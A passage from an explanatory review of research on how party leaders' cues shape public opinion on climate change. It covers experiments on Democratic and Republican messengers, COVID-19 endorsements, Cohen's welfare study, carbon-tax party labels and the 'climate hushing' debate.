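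The evidence that Democratic statements cause a backlash among strong Republicans is better than the evidence that they raise national concern, because only the backlash is supported by an experiment. But the backlash is probably a reaction to the politicians more than to the subject, since in Carmichael and colleagues' data, more climate stories on the broadcast networks were associated with higher Republican concern. The net effect of Democratic warnings on national concern remains unclear.

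### Endorsements and information during COVID-19

Research on COVID-19 gives a better idea of when backlash appears. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten survey experiments with 85,191 respondents, run between 2020 and 2022. The experiments tested whether endorsements, official guidance and factual information changed people's views on masks and their willingness to be vaccinated.

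In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, researchers asked 14,946 people whether they would get a free one with fast-track approval and only mild side effects. Some respondents also read that a person or institution had endorsed it. About two-thirds of those who saw no endorsement said they would probably get the vaccine. An endorsement from President Donald Trump lowered that share by 9.2 percentage points on average, making Democrats less willing and strong Republicans somewhat more willing.

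Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised willingness to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, with little difference between the parties. When Trump and Fauci endorsed the vaccine together, the average loss and the polarization both disappeared. Democrats can therefore react against a Republican president much as strong Republicans reacted against Democrats on climate, even when he recommends something most Democrats already wanted. Some may also have had a practical reason, because Trump's support for a fast-tracked vaccine a few weeks before an election might have suggested that it was rushed.

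The researchers repeated the test in spring 2021 with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. An endorsement from President Joe Biden lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 9.7 points, and one from Barack Obama lowered it by 10.9. This time willingness fell among Democrats as well as Republicans, which surprised the researchers and doesn't look like a reaction against the other party. They suggest that the Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had weak ties to their party, or that any endorsement made people suspect something was wrong with the vaccine. Fauci's average effect had also turned slightly negative, though it was no longer statistically significant. Most people who wanted a vaccine had left the sample by then, so the two rounds can't show how the same people's reactions changed.

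Official guidance had more consistent effects. In June 2021, the researchers asked people about wearing masks indoors. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then advised that only unvaccinated people needed masks. For half the respondents, the researchers added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to the option that matched this advice. The words raised support for that option by 6 points from 23.7%, with about the same increase in both parties. In September, after the CDC again recommended masks for everyone, the same words added 1.5 points to support for the option matching its advice, which was already at 68%.

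Facts about the virus and the vaccines also moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts, although some messages had almost no effect. In one test, the researchers asked unvaccinated people to imagine hearing from a friend, a doctor or the CDC that over 90% of hospitalized COVID-19 patients were unvaccinated and that the new Delta variant was as contagious as chicken pox. Three of the five information experiments ruled out a difference of more than 10 points between the effects on each party, but the other two were too imprecise to do so.

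The paper's title contrasts endorsements with information, which is a little misleading because telling people that the CDC recommends something also tells them who supports it. The difference may be that the CDC and Fauci weren't politicians, and the researchers conclude that authorities do better when they are "not expressly political figures." The comparison is rough because the guidance experiments asked about mask rules and the endorsement experiments asked about getting a vaccine. The team also designed the experiments quickly for its public health partners and didn't preregister the analyses, so it had more freedom to choose how to analyze the data.

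For climate, this suggests that the backlash depends on the messenger being a prominent politician. But a scientific agency can also become a partisan symbol, and Fauci's later results suggest that the public may stop seeing an expert as neutral.

### Whether Democrats should talk less about climate

After Trump won the 2024 election, many Democrats stopped using the phrase "climate change." Axios' *Democrats retreat on the Green New Deal* (2025) reported that Democrats in Congress had mentioned the Green New Deal, their best-known climate proposal, six times in three months on social media and on the floor, the fewest since it became prominent in 2018. Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced ‘Climate Hushing’* analyzed their press releases, and CleanTechnica's *After A Long, Hot Summer, “Climate-Hushing” Is Missing The Moment* (2026) quotes researchers who say mentions have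 fallen 80% since 2021.

The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, had recommended the change in September 2025 under the heading "Don't Say Climate Change." Most of the battleground-state voters it polled agreed that climate change was a problem, but they ranked it below issues such as affordability and strongly associated the term with Democrats, according to Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* In a December playbook, Searchlight urged the party to move on from "alarmist rhetoric" (Bravender 2025, *Democratic think tank plans to ditch climate ‘purity’*).

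Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had given many of the Senate's climate speeches, called the people offering this advice "climate hushers." He argued, "When leaders don't talk about something, enthusiasm falls among voters," which is close to the 2012 finding about Democratic statements.

The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and his colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested the advice in two surveys of about 3,500 people combined in the summer of 2026. *'Climate hushing' has swept the Democratic Party* (Yoder, 2026) reported the results in the magazine Grist, and Kiowa County Press' *Poll* reprinted the article. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical candidates whose priorities the researchers had assigned at random. Making climate change a top priority raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 4.5 percentage points among all voters. It made no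 difference among people open to voting Republican and hurt the candidate among committed Republicans. Gabriel De Roche, who worked on the surveys, told Kiowa County Press that the gain came among voters open to supporting Democrats.

These results are compatible with Merkley and Stecula's. Both studies found a negative reaction among the most loyal Republicans, whose votes a Democratic candidate is unlikely to win. A party trying to win an election can therefore ignore that reaction, but it is a problem for anyone trying to reduce Republican skepticism.

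The surveys also asked about a government program to invest in wind and solar power. About two-thirds of respondents, including roughly 60% of Republicans, supported it whether its stated goal was to address climate change, develop new energy sources or reduce pollution. That counts against the claim by Searchlight's chief of staff, Danielle Deiseroth, that the words "climate change" are inherently polarizing. But the comparison didn't vary the messenger, so it doesn't show how Republicans would react if a Democratic leader proposed the program.

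The candidate experiment doesn't answer another of Deiseroth's objections, that talking about climate could crowd out a more persuasive message about energy prices. Her colleague Tré Easton similarly told Yoder that he would advise a candidate to look for the issue with the biggest benefit. Respondents in the surveys ranked climate change 12th of 15 issues, far behind the cost of living. In an experiment, people read every priority on the page, whereas a real campaign gets only a few seconds of most voters' attention, and its opponents will respond.

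Each side also points to elections it has won. Liam Kerr of WelcomePAC, a center-left political action committee, cites Representative Jared Golden of Maine, who advertised his opposition to Biden's "electric car mandate" and won reelection in a district Trump won by almost 10 points. Michelle Deatrick, who chairs the Democratic National Committee's climate council, cites Democrats who won seats on Georgia's utility commission with a message that combined affordability, renewable energy and climate. We can't tell from either example how the candidates would have done with a different message.

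Other evidence suggests that the climate issue helps Democrats slightly, or at least doesn't hurt them. *Conventional wisdom says climate change is a losing issue for Trump opponents* (Yoder, 2026) cites a study co-authored by the economist Matt Burgess, which estimated that Republicans would have gained about 3% in the 2020 popular vote if climate change had not been an issue. In April 2026, the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found that 42% of registered voters wanted candidates to talk more often about reducing global warming, while 23% wanted them to talk about it less.

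By October, *Climate Change Is on the Ballot* (Featherstone, 2026) described Democrats who linked environmental problems to household costs, often without naming climate change. Easton sees a longer-term reason to keep quiet about climate change, arguing that lasting policy becomes harder once voters see an issue as one party's pet project. Mildenberger replies that Congress won't pass a climate bill if nobody is talking about the problem. He credits the debate before the 2020 election with creating momentum for the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate law that Democrats passed in 2022 and Republicans mostly repealed in 2025.

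The drop in Democratic messages is a weak test of the backlash theory, which predicts that Republican skepticism should ease when Democrats say less about climate. Breakthrough Journal's *The Climate Hushing Is Coming from Inside the House* argues that Democrats went quiet because of inflation, higher interest rates and wars abroad, all of which could change public opinion on their own. Republican leaders also kept talking about climate. Trump was still attacking "the green new scam" at Davos in January 2026, and in Merkley and Stecula's data, hostile Republican cues were linked to Republican skepticism at least as strongly as Democratic cues were.

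## Party endorsements and support for climate policy

A party's endorsement can change people's opinion of a carbon tax without changing whether they believe the planet is warming. Experiments that attach party labels to climate policies mostly measure support for those policies. They build on psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's research on welfare policy.

### Cohen's welfare experiments

For *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong views on welfare, and told them the study was about memory. Each student read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. In the generous version, a family with one child would get almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and day care, job training and two years of college tuition. In the harsh version, the family would get $250 a month and partial medical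 insurance, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. No real program at the time was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second.

Cohen also varied who supported the plan. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed it, and the other half read the reverse. All the students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

Liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Liberals didn't favor the generous plan more than conservatives did once both groups knew where the parties stood. The students said party had little influence on their opinions, rating the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25.

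In a later study in the same paper, Cohen found that the endorsement changed what students assumed the policy would do and which moral values they connected with it. A conservative may picture a job training program as people learning skills if told that Republicans support it, but as a handout if told that Democrats do. Either way, they would feel they were judging the policy on its merits, which might explain why the students didn't notice the influence.

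Students also rated a plan higher when it went against the reputation of the party backing it. Cohen had not predicted this result, but it matters more for choosing messengers. When Republicans backed the plans, the generous one averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. When Democrats backed them, the harsh one averaged 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Cohen suggested that people may prefer moderates, think harder about surprising messages, or trust those who speak against their own side's bias.

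Cohen's first study included only 72 students after exclusions, and he had picked them for being partisan. Each report also quoted politicians from both parties, so the students read some partisan arguments along with the endorsement. Cohen expected weaker effects on issues such as abortion, where people already know what is at stake for them. Carbon pricing is closer to welfare than to abortion, because few voters have a settled view of how it should work.

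### Carbon policies with party labels

Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, tested the effect of party endorsements in a 2014 experiment with a national panel of 1,056 Americans. Participants read about either cap-and-trade, which Democrats had championed, or a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which some conservatives preferred because the government would cut other taxes by the same amount. Half read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and House Republicans opposed it, and the rest read the reverse.

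Van Boven and colleagues reported in a reply to a critic that 68% of Republicans supported the policy when their own party proposed it and 49% did when Democrats proposed it. Among Democrats, 83% supported it when their own party proposed it and 68% when Republicans did. The effect was about the same for both policies, although people in both parties slightly preferred the carbon tax. Party sponsorship also affected whether people would email their representative in support. Among Republicans, 30% agreed to for a Republican proposal and 22% for a Democratic one.

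The partisan gap was 34 percentage points when Democrats proposed the policy and zero when Republicans did. But total support across the two parties hardly changed, at about 67% for a Democratic proposal and 68% for a Republican one, because gains among Republicans offset losses among Democrats. More even support could still help a bill in Congress, where a policy with moderate support in both parties may survive a change of government. It would help much less with a ballot measure that needs only a majority.

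Every participant read that one party supported the policy and the other opposed it, so we can't tell whether Republicans were following their own leaders or rejecting the Democrats. The experiment also didn't test a proposal that both parties supported.

### Overestimating other partisans

Van Boven and colleagues also asked participants to guess how the average Democrat and the average Republican would rate the same proposal on a scale from −3 to +3. Participants' guesses were about right when the proposal came from the rater's own party, but much too low when it came from the other party.

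| | Proposed by own party | Proposed by other party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, actual rating | 0.67 | −0.07 | 0.74 |
| Republicans, as others guessed | 0.93 | −0.82 | 1.75 |
| Democrats, actual rating | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Democrats, as others guessed | 1.55 | −0.05 | 1.60 |

Participants thought party labels moved other people more than twice as much as they did. Republicans were close to neutral on Democratic climate proposals, but people expected them to be clearly opposed.

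The researchers argue that this mistake feeds the division, because a Republican who thinks other Republicans hate a policy will hesitate to support it. Their statistical analysis fits that account, since people's own support tended to change when a label changed what they expected of their party's members. But people also tend to assume that others agree with them, so the label may have changed their own opinion first and their guess about others afterward. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run an experiment that corrected some people's guesses and then measured their support.

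### Real endorsements in Washington and Australia

Those two experiments used made-up endorsements. Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, used real ones from the 2016 campaign over a carbon tax initiative in Washington State. They randomly assigned 504 prospective voters to see either Democrats endorsing the initiative and Republicans opposing it, or the reverse. They then ran a second, preregistered version with 1,178 people. Democrats supported the initiative more than Republicans did whichever party endorsed it, but the gap was wider when the endorsements came from Democrats.

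Ehret and colleagues found that party cues influenced even voters who believed in climate change, and that voters who knew more about the policy were more polarized. Tappin and Mckay's experiments instead found that policy information weakens party cues. The results may differ because Tappin and Mckay randomly assigned people to receive information, while Ehret and colleagues measured what voters already knew. Voters who have read a lot about a ballot initiative have probably also heard where the parties stand, and may care more about politics, so the randomized result is better evidence about what information itself does.

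Washington's voters rejected the initiative, and another carbon tax in 2018. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, found that ideology explained 90% of the variation in the vote across precincts. They measured ideology by how precincts voted on other initiatives, so precincts that voted conservatively on those also voted against the carbon tax. Voters there could have been following endorsements or could have disliked taxes.

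Australia is a rare case in which leaders of both main parties backed the same climate policy. Kousser and Tranter (2018), in *The influence of political leaders on climate change attitudes*, included two questions in a national mail survey that 1,211 people completed between August 2015 and April 2016. One asked about an emissions trading scheme, a form of cap-and-trade. Half the questionnaires added that both Labor leader Bill Shorten and Liberal leader Malcolm Turnbull favored it. The Liberals govern with the National Party in a conservative Coalition, and Turnbull became prime minister during the survey.

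The other question was about the national renewable energy target. Its added sentence said that Shorten wanted to keep the target, while the Coalition government of Tony Abbott, Turnbull's predecessor, wanted to cut it.

| Party supported | Favor emissions trading: no leaders named | Favor emissions trading: both leaders in favor | Keep renewable target: no leaders named | Keep renewable target: leaders divided |
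|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 97% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Labor | 89% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Coalition | 49% | 58% | 70% | 54% |
| None | 74% | 72% | 84% | 84% |

When the leaders disagreed, the gap between Labor and Coalition supporters on the renewable target grew from about 13 points to 30, almost entirely because Coalition supporters turned against it. When the leaders agreed, the gap on emissions trading shrank from about 40 points to 22. People who supported no party barely changed their views either time, as we would expect if the leaders' names mattered because of party loyalty.

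Kousser and Tranter see the second result as a sign that agreement between leaders could end the gridlock over climate policy. It does show that some Coalition supporters' views could change. But about half the narrowing came from Labor supporters, who became less likely to favor emissions trading when they learned that Turnbull agreed with Shorten. The researchers suggest that Turnbull's approval made the plan look less environmentally ambitious. Support across the whole sample went from 70% to 71%, so a conservative's endorsement again changed the makeup of the policy's supporters more than their number.

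The evidence for convergence is also weaker than the evidence for division. The 16-point fall among Coalition supporters was statistically significant by itself, but neither their 9-point rise on emissions trading nor the drop among Labor supporters was. The researchers found a significant effect only when they tested whether the overall pattern differed by party, and that result fell just short of significance after they accounted for people's beliefs about climate change.

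Turnbull's career also shows why leaders seldom try this. In 2009 he negotiated an emissions trading plan with the Labor government, then lost the party leadership to Abbott by one vote. Liberal MP Andrew Southcott told the researchers that his colleagues had acted under pressure from rural voters worried about the economy. Although the experiment demonstrates that voters respond to party leaders, voters were also influencing those leaders in 2009.

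### Belief in the science

None of these experiments tested whether an endorsement changes beliefs about warming itself. Van Boven and colleagues asked about climate change before describing the policy, so the party label came too late to affect the answers. They counted 70% of Republicans as believers in 2014, a generous count that includes anyone whose average agreement with four statements about climate change was even slightly above neutral.

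The psychologist Elke Weber objected that the original article by Van Boven and colleagues seemed to treat climate skepticism as no longer a problem. In their reply, the researchers agreed that skepticism remains a serious barrier. They reported that belief in climate change accounted for about 35% of the variation in support for carbon pricing, and that the match between a person's party and the policy's sponsor accounted for about 4% of the remaining variation. Belief looks far more important by this measure, although some people may doubt climate change because they dislike the proposed solutions.

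The case that party leaders influence belief in the science rests more on the work of the political scientist Michael Tesler. The Monkey Cage's blog post *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) includes some of his early graphs, which showed that educated liberals and conservatives disagreed more about global warming than less educated ones did. This pattern fits Zaller's model, but it could also mean that educated people are better at finding reasons for what they already believe.

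Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested the idea by comparing climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. Exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no relation to their doubts about evolution. If following the news simply made conservatives more suspicious of scientists, those who followed it most should have had more doubts about both. The likely reason for the difference is that politicians constantly argue about climate change in the news, while people get their views on evolution mostly from church and family.

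In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that something about conservatism itself makes well-informed people reject climate science. Tesler also compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where political interest significantly predicted both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

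People choose how much news to follow, so these comparisons can't prove that the news caused the skepticism. Tesler therefore added a national survey experiment. It suggested that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not reduce skepticism about evolution.

Tesler's finding is more encouraging than the result of Merkley and Stecula's experiment, in which a supportive Republican message did not make strong Republicans less skeptical than no message. One possible reason is that Tesler asked about a change in the position of Republicans in Congress, while people may read a message from some Republicans as a sign that the party is split. Tesler's finding is also about Americans in general, while Merkley and Stecula's is about strong Republicans. The contrast with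 evolution suggests that leaders may be able to change beliefs people took from politics, but not those they learned elsewhere.

### The speaker and the speech

A party label in a survey doesn't include the reasons a leader would usually give. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) tested how much of a leader's influence comes from those reasons, in an experiment with 13,099 Democrats and Republicans during the 2020 election. It used two televised addresses on immigration, one by Barack Obama and one by Donald Trump, and took from each a passage favorable to immigrants and a passage favoring stricter enforcement. Some participants heard the president himself. Others heard an actor read the same words and were told they came from a presidential speech, but not whose. A control group heard nothing.

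Everyone then answered 16 questions about immigrants and immigration policy, which the researchers combined into an index. Compared with the control group, people who heard a president moved by about 2% to 8% in the direction of the speech, and the change was significant in seven of eight cases. Even speeches by the other party's president produced no significant backlash. The actor's version moved people by 2% to 5%, so in most cases nearly all of the effect came from the words rather than from the president speaking them.

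Knowing that the president was the speaker added to a speech's effect only when he contradicted his own party's position and the listeners were his own supporters. Trump's speech in favor of immigrants moved Republicans by 6.9%, and about 60% of that came from knowing it was Trump. Obama's speech on enforcement moved Democrats by 7.6%, and 44% of that came from knowing it was Obama. The researchers also played clips of each president pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey and found that just hearing his voice did not change opinions about immigration.

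They explain the pattern with a formula for how much a listener's belief changes on learning who wrote an anonymous speech:

change in belief = (1 − chance the listener gave this speaker) × (belief if this speaker said it − belief if someone else said it)

The first part measures surprise, and the second measures how much more the listener trusts this speaker than the alternatives. In an invented example, a Republican hears an actor read a passage praising immigrants and thinks there is a 20% chance it came from Trump. She would put the probability that immigration is good for the country at 60% if it did and 50% if it didn't, so before learning the source she puts it at 52%. Learning that the passage came from Trump raises her estimate by 0.8 × 10, or 8 points. If she had already been 90% sure it was his, it would rise by only 1 point.

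The experiment may understate how much leaders matter when they say what everyone expects of them. A listener who hears an actor read a typical Trump speech about the border may recognize it at once, so the "anonymous" version already includes Trump's influence. The experiment also measured opinions right after the recording, and with only one speaker per party it couldn't separate the effect of Trump from the effect of a Republican president.

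Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand also found in 2023 that arguments persuade partisans even when their own party's leader takes the other side. But the leader's opposition can still outweigh the argument. Suppose that an argument for a policy raises support by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. If the two effects add up, support will fall by 2 points among people who encounter both, even though the argument worked as well as it would have without the leader.

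Chong and Mullinix (2019) likewise found that on many issues voters respond to a policy's substance at least as much as to its sponsor. Parties had more influence when a policy was unfamiliar or its ideological meaning was unclear, and less once voters could work out what it would do. Cohen's students followed their parties even though they had read and remembered the policy details, perhaps because they didn't know what welfare normally pays and relied on the parties to judge whether $250 a month was generous.

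Party influence should therefore be greater for an unfamiliar carbon pricing scheme than for a simple proposal to build wind farms. Good arguments should help in either case, but they may not outweigh a trusted leader's opposition.

### Trump and Republican opinion

Trump's presidency allows a test of these ideas outside a survey, because he has repeatedly dismissed global warming and his supporters hear from him often. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025), an article in the *International Political Science Review*, examines whether he made Republicans more skeptical of global warming.

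Polls from Trump's first term don't suggest that he made Republicans less likely to believe in climate change. In a Monmouth University survey reported in Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe*, the share of Republicans who believed in it had risen from 49% in 2015 to 64%. The survey included only 802 adults. If each round included about 225 Republicans, the margin of error for the change would be around 9 points, so a 15-point rise is probably real. In Yale's surveys, more Republicans were also worried about climate change in Trump's first seven months than ever before.

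Moderates leaving the party over Trump can't easily explain the increase, because their departure should have lowered the Republican figure. The trend isn't consistent across polls, though. Van Boven and colleagues found that Republican belief in climate change fell from 70% in 2014 to 63% in late 2016, but they used different survey firms in the two years and warned against reading the difference as a trend.

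Republican opinion was evidently not fixed, but there is little sign that Trump made Republicans more doubtful. Their belief in global warming might still have risen further under a president who accepted the science. He may also have affected Democrats more than Republicans. Grist describes his remarks as signals that supporters can follow and critics can reject, so a tweet mocking global warming could widen the partisan gap just by making Democrats more certain.

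*Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?* gives a more general reason to expect little effect, citing research that finds presidents' power to shape public attitudes "much more limited than popularly imagined." The immigration experiment suggests another reason, which is that Trump's climate denials could hardly surprise Republicans. By 2017 they had heard their leaders question climate science for two decades, and Trump himself had done so for years. His speech in favor of immigrants surprised them and shifted their opinions. A climate warning from Trump would test how far Republicans follow him on climate much better than anything he said in his first term.

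## Republicans who break with their party on climate

Two experiments that tested climate messages from Republicans less prominent than Trump seem to disagree. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, found that Republican politicians who accepted the science were more persuasive than scientists. Zhou (2016), in *Full of Hot Air?*, found that Republicans became less supportive of climate action after reading messages in favor of it, even when the speaker was a Republican.

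### Correcting a Republican senator

Benegal and Scruggs recruited 1,338 people through Mechanical Turk. Everyone read a short article in which Senator James Inhofe called climate regulations "alarmist" and the claim of man-made warming untrue. One group read only this article. The other three also read a paragraph in which Inhofe's critics cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had concluded that humans caused most of the warming since 1950 and that temperatures could rise by as much as 4.8°C by 2100. The paragraph ended with the quoted claim that when over 90% of the world's scientists agree, it's time to defer to the experts.

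The three versions differed only in whom they quoted: James Hansen, a climatologist who had worked at NASA for decades; Senator Whitehouse; or Representative Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican. The words actually came from Chris Christie, the state's Republican governor. Because the wording was identical, any difference in responses should come from the speaker. But the wording may have put Hansen at a disadvantage, because a scientist who tells people to defer to the experts is, unlike a politician, recommending his own judgment.

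Participants then rated on 1-to-10 scales whether scientists generally agree that the earth has been getting warmer, whether climate change is mainly due to human activity, and how important a problem it is. These questions measure perceived scientific consensus, personal belief and concern, which don't always match. In a 2018 Gallup poll cited in The Monkey Cage, 42% of Republicans said there was a scientific consensus on climate change, but only 35% said human activity causes global warming.

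Perceived consensus was probably the easiest of the three to change, because the correction had just told people the answer. In *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, Rode and Ditto (2021) reviewed experiments that tested messages about scientific consensus. Nearly all the messages raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree, but their effects on personal beliefs and policy support were much less consistent. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) found that corrections citing a consensus never worked better than ordinary ones on climate change, COVID-19 or vaccines.

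The Republican politicians were most persuasive with Republicans and independents on all three questions. Their advantage was greatest on concern, where they had as much as 15% more influence than the scientists. In an interview for Michigan Public's *Study* (2018), Benegal said that Republican participants changed their views most, and that the scientists' correction also worked on Republicans and independents, though less well. The Democratic politicians did only slightly better than no correction. Even Democrats agreed with the science more after hearing it from Republicans than from their own party, although most of them already agreed, so their views could change little.

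An earlier pilot study with 969 people gives an idea of the size of these effects. The senator in the article was Mitch McConnell, and the corrections used different wording for each source. The table shows the Republican participants' average answers.

| Republicans in the pilot, scale of 1 to 10 | Denial only | Scientists' correction | Democrats' correction | Republicans' correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
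| Climate change exists | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Human activity affects it | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The Republican correction raised belief that climate change exists by 1.2 points, about half a standard deviation. The evidence that it also raised belief in human causes, by 0.8 points, is weaker. The researchers marked that increase as significant at the 5% level, but their t-statistic of 1.63 gives a p-value of about 0.11. The Republicans' effects were only 0.4 and 0.6 points larger than the scientists', differences that could easily be due to chance in groups of 64 and 46 people.

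The main study was larger, but only about 20% of the participants called themselves Republicans, or roughly 67 in each group. The researchers also counted independents who leaned Republican, which adds some more. If answers varied as much as in the pilot, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of Republicans would still be about 0.8 points. The evidence that Republicans are more persuasive than scientists is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are more persuasive than Democrats.

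Comparisons within each party are also safer than averages for the whole sample, because Democrats made up 47% of the people who read the Republican correction but 36% of those who read the Democratic one. The researchers had dropped anyone who couldn't say afterward that Inhofe was skeptical, and dropping people after they have read different articles can unbalance groups that started out alike.

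A bigger problem is that every group read Senator Inhofe's denial, so we don't know what people would have said without it. We therefore can't tell a correction that only undid his influence from one that left people more worried than they were before the study.

### Shared party, cost or surprise

Benegal and Scruggs have given several explanations for the Republicans' advantage. On Michigan Public, Benegal stressed "tribal messaging or social identification," meaning people trust members of their own political group. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, he and Scruggs suggested that Republicans who accept the science are more persuasive because they risk negative consequences for doing so and because they are "surprising." In The Monkey Cage, they added that an unusual position may attract more attention.

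Shared party can't fully explain the results, because independents and Democrats also responded better to the Republican messengers. It might explain why Republican participants' views changed most, but their views also had the most room to change. To separate the effects of shared party and dissent, researchers would need politicians from each party both to warn about climate change and to say that the danger is exaggerated. If shared party matters most, Republican participants should trust the Republican politician whichever message he gives. If dissent matters most, they should find the Republican's warning and the Democrat's doubts especially persuasive.

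Afrouzi and colleagues used this kind of design in their immigration experiment. Naming the president helped only when he contradicted his party and the audience was his own supporters. This suggests the effect depends on both dissent and a shared party, though it doesn't explain why Democrats in the climate study responded to Republicans.

To separate the effect of political risk from the effect of surprise, researchers would need to compare speakers whose views are equally unexpected but who face different risks. They could tell some participants that a Republican senator faces a primary challenge over his climate views, and tell others that he is about to retire. If risk matters, the senator should be more persuasive when he has a seat to lose. They could also describe a senator who has given the same warning for twenty years and keeps losing donors over it, which would keep the risk but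 remove most of the surprise.

The study makes none of these comparisons. Participants learned nothing about what Smith or the other Republicans in the article, Senators John Thune and Kelly Ayotte, stood to lose. The researchers deliberately chose less famous politicians than in the pilot, and few participants would have known already. Those who did might have thought Smith and Ayotte risked little because their states had voted for Obama twice.

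The article also said that "several Republicans" had criticized Inhofe. Some readers may have taken this as news that the party was changing its mind. If so, they were following an in-group cue, and the speakers' credibility mattered less. Benegal and Scruggs cite a similar finding by Adam Berinsky, that Republicans were especially good at countering rumors about "death panels" in health-care reform. But a Republican who denies that rumor is also a fellow party member who is saying something unexpected and taking a risk, so the same explanations apply to Berinsky's finding.

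### Backlash even with a Republican speaker

Zhou surveyed 476 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents around the start of March 2014. Eight groups read a paragraph in which a fictional former congressman called for government action on climate change. The paragraph identified him as a Republican or a Democrat and used one of four frames. A control group read a neutral sentence about climate change as a political issue.

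Participants then answered questions about regulating polluters, taxing them and relying on government to solve the problem. Zhou combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 18. The control group averaged 8.6, slightly below the neutral point of 9, and all eight paragraphs lowered support. The table shows each paragraph's difference from the control group, with asterisks for statistically significant results.

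| Frame | Republican speaker | Democratic speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| National security | −2.5* | −2.3* |
| Moral duty to future generations | −0.2 | −2.4* |
| Natural disasters | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Averaged over the four frames, support fell by 1.2 points with a Republican speaker and 1.5 points with a Democrat. The difference, about a quarter of a point on an 18-point scale, is too small to distinguish from no effect. The Republican label seemed to help with the moral frame and hurt with the economic one, but Zhou found no consistent pattern by speaker or frame.

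The evidence for backlash in the whole sample is weaker than Zhou suggested on the blog RealClimate. Zhou wrote that Republicans became more opposed to government action and less willing to act themselves. Across all eight groups, support for government action was 1.3 points lower than in the control group, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.073). The drop in willingness to act personally could easily have been chance (p = 0.20). The paragraphs did make people significantly more certain of their opinions.

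Backlash was much clearer among the 37% of participants who were very interested in politics. Their support for government action fell by 3.2 points, while everyone else's hardly changed. This fits Zaller's model, in which attentive partisans resist unwelcome messages most.

All these comparisons depend on one control group of about 50 people, perhaps 20 of whom were very interested in politics. If those 20 were by chance unusually sympathetic to climate policy, every paragraph would appear to have backfired. They averaged 8.2, close to the control group's overall average, which is a little suspicious because Republicans who are very interested in politics are usually the most opposed.

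### Why the two experiments differ

Both results could still be right, because the experiments measured change from different starting points. Benegal and Scruggs compared people who read a correction with people who had just read a denial, while Zhou's control group had read no argument at all. Merkley and Stecula's experiment fits both results, since their supportive Republican cue only offset the other cues. A Republican who accepts the science can probably offset a denial by another Republican, but there is much less evidence that he can make Republicans more accepting of the science than they were at the start.

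The studies also measured different outcomes. Many Republicans dislike taxes and regulation whatever they think about warming, so Zhou's participants could have rejected the remedy without becoming more skeptical of the science. *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?* found that correcting Trump's misstatements made people's factual beliefs more accurate without changing their policy preferences. The speakers differed too. Zhou's was a former congressman with no seat to lose, which makes him a poor test of the idea that dissenters are credible because of what they could lose by speaking out.

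Rode and Ditto suggest that the results are also mixed because the messages differed. In the studies they reviewed, Republican sources worked when they endorsed a specific policy, as in Van Boven and colleagues' experiment on carbon pricing, but not when they delivered a general climate message. Benegal and Scruggs's study is an exception, because its Republican sources worked even though they endorsed only the science and no policy.

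### Telling Republicans what other Republicans believe

Van Boven and colleagues suspected that people hesitate to support climate policy because they misjudge what others in their party think. In *Is information enough?*, Pompeo and Serdarevic (2021) came close to testing that idea with an experiment at the University of Nottingham that corrected a related mistake. They asked 2,319 Republicans to guess how many out of 100 people in an earlier survey agreed that climate change was happening. Half guessed for Republicans, and the rest guessed for Americans of any party. The average guess for Republicans was 54, but the true number was about 76.

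The researchers then gave the correct figure to about half of each group. Everyone could authorize a researcher-funded $1 donation to ConservAmerica, an environmental group formerly called Republicans for Environmental Protection. Afterward, participants said what they thought the Republican Party's position was.

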